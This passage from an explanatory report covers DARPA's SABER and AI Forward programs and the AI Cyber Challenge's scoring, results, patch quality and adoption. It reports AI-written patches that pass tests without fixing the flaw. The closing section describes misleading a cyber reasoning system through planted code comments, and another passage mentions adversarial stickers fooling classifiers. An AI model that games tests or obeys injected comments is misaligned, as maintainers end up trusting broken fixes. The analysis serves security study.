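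A year later, DARPA conceded much of this. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and had access to the AI's inner workings, so the results might not carry over to a battlefield (DARPA, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, 2025). Dust, distance and movement might spoil an attack that works in the laboratory, but an opponent might also combine several weak attacks into a serious one.

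DARPA's SABER program, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is building a red team, a group authorized to act as the enemy and expose weaknesses in military AI before a real enemy does. The team is to test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in repeated exercises under field conditions. DARPA's *SABER* limits the targets to systems the military could deploy within one to three years. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the program lasts 24 months, so it cannot finish before mid-2027.

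SABER also leaves out language models. When asked whether they were in scope, DARPA said the focus was on "discriminative AI", meaning systems that classify inputs and do not generate text or images (DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025)). That limit is reasonable for a two-year program about vehicles and aircraft. But even a successful SABER would leave an important part of military AI untested, because the targeting agents that Tucker described for Defense One in 2026 are a kind of software that usually runs on language models.

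### What DARPA means by trustworthy

DARPA brought these concerns together in AI Forward, the successor to AI Next. In its launch announcement, DARPA (2023) asked for AI that operates reliably, interacts appropriately with people and meets national needs ethically. It named three research areas: theory that establishes what a system can and cannot do, engineering that makes systems work outside the laboratory, and teamwork between people and AI. DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks new directions* (2023) cites an official who said the agency particularly wanted directions that commercial investment might not support.

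About 200 people attended two workshops that summer. Kathleen Fisher, then the director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, recalled in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023) that they produced roughly 800 ideas and narrowed them to 35. One proposal was to add friction so that people would stop and think instead of being lulled by an AI's confident tone, which fits XAI's emphasis on appropriate trust. The workshops were to lead to three small AI Exploration projects.

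DefenseScoop reported that the White House later requested $310 million for AI Forward in fiscal 2025. That nearly matches Federal Budget IQ's figure for DARPA's core AI funding that year, so AI Forward, like AI Next, may largely be a name for the existing AI budget.

DARPA counts AI as trustworthy only if people who stake their lives on it are not foolish to do so, and the condition about foolishness does most of the work. A friendly interface can persuade people to trust a machine, but whether they are foolish depends on the machine and on what they know about it. In practice the definition combines three properties:

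- Understanding: users can tell what the system is good at and when to doubt it. XAI worked on this.
- Reliability: the system does its job in ordinary use and when conditions change, with nobody trying to interfere. This is mainly the engineering part of AI Forward.
- Resistance to deception: the system still works when an opponent is trying to mislead it. GARD built defenses for this, and SABER tests how systems in the field hold up.

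A system can have any one of these properties without the others. The wolf detector was easy to understand once someone explained it, but it was still unreliable. An accurate image classifier may be easy to fool, and one that resists attacks may still fail in fog.

Reliability may be the hardest of the three to establish for military use. Turek said in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Needs Trustworthy AI to Support Warfighters* that the military often cares most about unusual events, for which there is little training data. There is little test data either. He added that some of the basic science of measuring and evaluating AI systems does not exist yet, which also makes it hard to write sensible rules for them.

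## What did the AI Cyber Challenge test, and what did it show?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) tested whether AI systems could find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted, and patched 43 of them. They also found flaws the organizers had not planted. The automation works and is fairly cheap, but many of the patches were wrong, and operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools.

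### The press record

Searches found no Defense One report on AIxCC, but one may exist, since they also missed the site's story on the 2020 dogfight contest. Two of its sister publications covered AIxCC. Government Executive's *DARPA edges closer to using AI to expose cyber vulnerabilities* (2024) covers the semifinal and draws on an interview that DARPA's program manager, Andrew Carney, gave to Nextgov/FCW (formerly Nextgov). Nextgov/FCW's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) covers the announcement of the winners.

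The semifinal article is more useful. It explains that DARPA planted flaws so it would know exactly what the systems should find. It also quotes someone outside the government, Heather Adkins of Google, though Google was a partner in the contest.

Defense One's article on the final quotes only DARPA officials and gets the main result wrong. It says the teams uncovered 70 planted flaws, but they found 54, and 70 was the number DARPA thought at the time that it had planted. Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give both numbers. DARPA later lowered the total to 63 after a recount, so percentages in articles from August 2025 no longer match DARPA's own.

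### How DARPA set up the contest

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to give competitors access to their technology, and the Open Source Security Foundation advised on the challenges. DARPA chose open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, because it is part of about 80% of modern software and volunteers often maintain it (DARPA, 2023).

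DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by AIxCC's winning team, explains that the earlier contest used simplified programs in a controlled testbed, while AIxCC teams worked on real software and could use language models.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) joined the contest in March 2024, with an interest in medical devices and hospital computers (DARPA, 2024). The announced prize money rose from $18.5 million at launch to $29.5 million, but the contest grew by less than that. According to DARPA's *AIxCC*, the larger total includes $7 million in small-business funding that DARPA had planned from the start. The other $4 million, announced in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023), matches the cost of two extra semifinal prizes of $2 million each, since DARPA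 first planned up to five and eventually gave seven. DARPA credited ARPA-H with enlarging the prize pool, but these two items explain the whole increase, so ARPA-H may have paid for prizes that DARPA had already announced.

To collect a prize and enter the final, teams had to agree to release their systems as open source. DARPA later confirmed that all seven finalists had done so.

### How a system finds and fixes a flaw

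DARPA calls the competitors' programs cyber reasoning systems. Suppose a program opens image files, and each file records its image's width. If the program doesn't check the width before copying the image into memory, a file with a false width can make it write past the space set aside for the image and overwrite other parts of memory. An attacker may be able to use this to take control of the computer.

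A cyber reasoning system can look for such a flaw by fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for failures. A small piece of code called a harness feeds the inputs to one part of the program. Tools called sanitizers stop the program when it misuses memory, even if it would otherwise have kept running.

Fuzzing works badly when inputs must follow strict rules. If a file is compressed, for example, almost any random change makes it unreadable, and the program rejects it before reaching the faulty code. Language models can work out the required format from the source code and write a short script that produces a suitable file. They can also pick out suspicious code for closer examination.

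The system then has to confirm the flaw with a proof of vulnerability, an input that reliably makes the program fail. For the image program, this would be a file with a false width.

To write a patch, a language model looks for the cause of the failure and edits the code. The system rebuilds the program, checks that the proof no longer works and usually runs the project's own tests. If something fails, the model tries again using the error message. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, used eight patching agents of different designs and stopped when any of them produced a patch that passed.

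The systems had to do all of this without human help. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automatic patching, notes that teams could not intervene after deploying their systems, so a single failure could stop a system permanently.

### Scoring

DARPA (2025) gave patching three times the weight of finding. The fullest account of the rules is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. Several of them belong to Team Atlanta and others helped organize the contest, so they know it well but are not neutral. In the final, a system could submit:

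- a proof of vulnerability, for 1 to 2 points
- a patch, for 3 to 6 points
- a judgment on whether a bug report from another tool was correct, for 0.5 to 1 point
- a bundle linking the submissions about one flaw, for up to 7 points, or as many as 7 lost if a link was wrong

Points for the first three fell over time, to half at the deadline. DARPA also cut a system's score on a challenge if too many of its submissions for that challenge were wrong. The cut was negligible with 90% correct, 6% with 50% correct, and 13% with 40% correct. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. Under this rule, a system could take some risks without losing much of its score, but indiscriminate guessing would lower it substantially.

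### The semifinal and the final

Nearly 40 systems entered the semifinal in August 2024. They worked on five well-known projects, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite3. According to DARPA (2024), they found 22 of the 59 planted flaws and patched 15. Team Atlanta's system also found a real bug in SQLite3.

In the much larger final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges. Each team had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The results are in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

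DARPA first believed it had planted 70 flaws. By that total, the teams found 77% and patched 61%. With the corrected total of 63, they found 86% and patched 68%. Either way, they patched 80% of the flaws they found. DARPA's corrected release wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified".

In the semifinal, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 68% of those they found. By the final, finding had improved far more than patching, and the average time to a patch had fallen from two hours to 45 minutes. But the challenges, budgets and language models all changed between the two rounds, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the teams' own engineering.

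They are also combined totals, and no single system did nearly as well. The table shows each team's results, with the numbers of correct and wrong submissions calculated from the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report. The submissions counted as wrong may include some real flaws.

| Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 6 | $103,300 |
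| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 5 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 43 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 46 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 0 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 1 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a small New York company, won $3 million, and Theori, a US and South Korean team, won $1.5 million. Without the penalty for wrong submissions, Theori would have come second and won $3 million.

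Scores differed mostly because some systems kept running and others didn't. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first but then stalled, probably after a challenge based on the network tool Wireshark that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its system, although it had found nearly as many flaws as the winner. The ranking is therefore a poor measure of which team had the best ideas about AI.

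DARPA's figure of $152 per task also needs care because it probably includes many duplicates. Nextgov/FCW compared it favorably with the cost of human labor, but Carney defines a task as any successful proof, patch, judgment or bundle. Dividing the total spending of $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,400 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, even with incorrect ones included. Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

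The cost per repaired flaw is a more useful measure. Together, the seven teams spent about $8,300 per planted flaw patched, but they were all doing the same work. Theori spent about $1,600 per correct patch, including finding the flaws. That is still cheap for security work, though the figure excludes the cost of two years of engineering.

### What planted flaws can prove

DARPA had a good reason to plant flaws. Publicly known flaws may appear in a language model's training data, and undiscovered flaws give no total to score against because nobody knows how many a program contains. But planted flaws may be easier than real ones. A few were backdoors marked with the word "flag", and a system only had to delete them.

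Zhang and colleagues tested the difficulty by running standard tools on the same 63 flaws. Ordinary fuzzing found 34. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 when given the proofs. The researchers concluded that a system that reliably applied these techniques would have placed in the top three. But most finalists also found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing missed, mainly because of language models.

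The contest also made the systems' task easier. The scored projects came with harnesses and build instructions, which many real projects lack. For about half of the planted flaws, the organizers pointed out the recent code change that contained the flaw, which narrowed the search.

The real flaws found in the contest are the best evidence against the criticism that it was artificial. DARPA announced 18 of them, with 11 patches, all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. They don't explain the difference, but they had access to the full competition database.

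The most serious limit is the quality of the patches. A bad patch can be worse than none if a maintainer believes it fixed the problem. Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts who read them found that 20 were wrong. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the wrong colors along edges. Others capped how many times a loop could run instead of fixing the mistake that made it endless. In the final, about half of all counted patches were wrong, although two teams produced most of the bad ones. Even Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits got 16% to 21% wrong.

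### Adoption since the final

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real-world software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These findings are strong evidence that the systems work outside the contest. The unspent money is harder to interpret because DARPA capped awards at $10,000 per project.

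Operators of critical infrastructure have been much harder to persuade. Theori had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some did not understand how the tools would fit their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with a US health department project on medical devices, but it had to build an entirely new system because the devices' software comes as machine code rather than readable source code.

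Releasing the finalists' systems as open source has not made them practical for volunteer maintainers. They ran on large cloud clusters and cost hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a volunteer needs a tool that runs cheaply on one machine.

Organizations also have to install a patch after it is written. Health care organizations take 491 days on average to patch their software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, so cutting the time to write a patch from two hours to 45 minutes makes little difference to them.

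DARPA chose Xint, Theori's commercial system, to look for flaws in messaging applications used in military communications, according to the company's announcement, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026). The announcement is about the award of the work, so it is not evidence of results.

### The frontier models of 2026

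In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. The finalists were not very impressed. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now".

He was partly right. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, or turning it into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation, but the gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations rose to more than three times their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four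 false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that had also featured in the AIxCC final.

AIxCC rewarded finding and patching vulnerabilities. To prove a vulnerability, entrants only had to make a program fail, which is much easier than taking control of it. The contest therefore did not measure the ability to take control of programs, which is the skill attackers need most and the one that advanced most clearly in 2026.

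The finalists also argue that their tools cost much less than the AI companies' products. They have an interest in saying so, and the contrast is partly misleading, because about 94% of their spending on language models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their systems are largely software built around other companies' models, and should improve as those models do.

The companies now build such systems themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI announced an automated system that had confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and written patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million (OpenAI, *A thousand fewer paths to root*). That is about $1,300 per flaw, less than Theori spent per patch in the final, and these were real flaws in one of the world's most closely examined programs. AI models' attack skills have advanced further too. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network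 that the UK's AI Security Institute had built for testing AI hackers (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

Patching has been slower to improve. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex real flaws, and both had low success rates. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The six flaws were deliberately hard and newer models may do better, but Zhang and colleagues found the same kinds of mistake in patches from the time of the contest.

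### Secure software is not secure AI

AIxCC used AI to make other software safer. Success in it is not evidence that the AI itself can withstand an attack, which is the subject of GARD and SABER, DARPA's programs on deceiving AI.

The two overlap a little, because an AI system runs on ordinary software, and a cyber reasoning system could repair a memory error in that software. But it could not repair an image classifier that mistakes a tank for a truck when someone adds a carefully designed sticker, because that weakness comes from what the classifier learned in training rather than from a faulty line of code.

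Attackers could target a cyber reasoning system itself. Its language model reads code written by strangers, who could add a comment to mislead it, for example by describing a dangerous function as already checked. Five of the 13 bug reports in the final were false, which tested whether systems would accept a mistaken claim, but no part of the score measured resistance to deliberate attacks on the AI.
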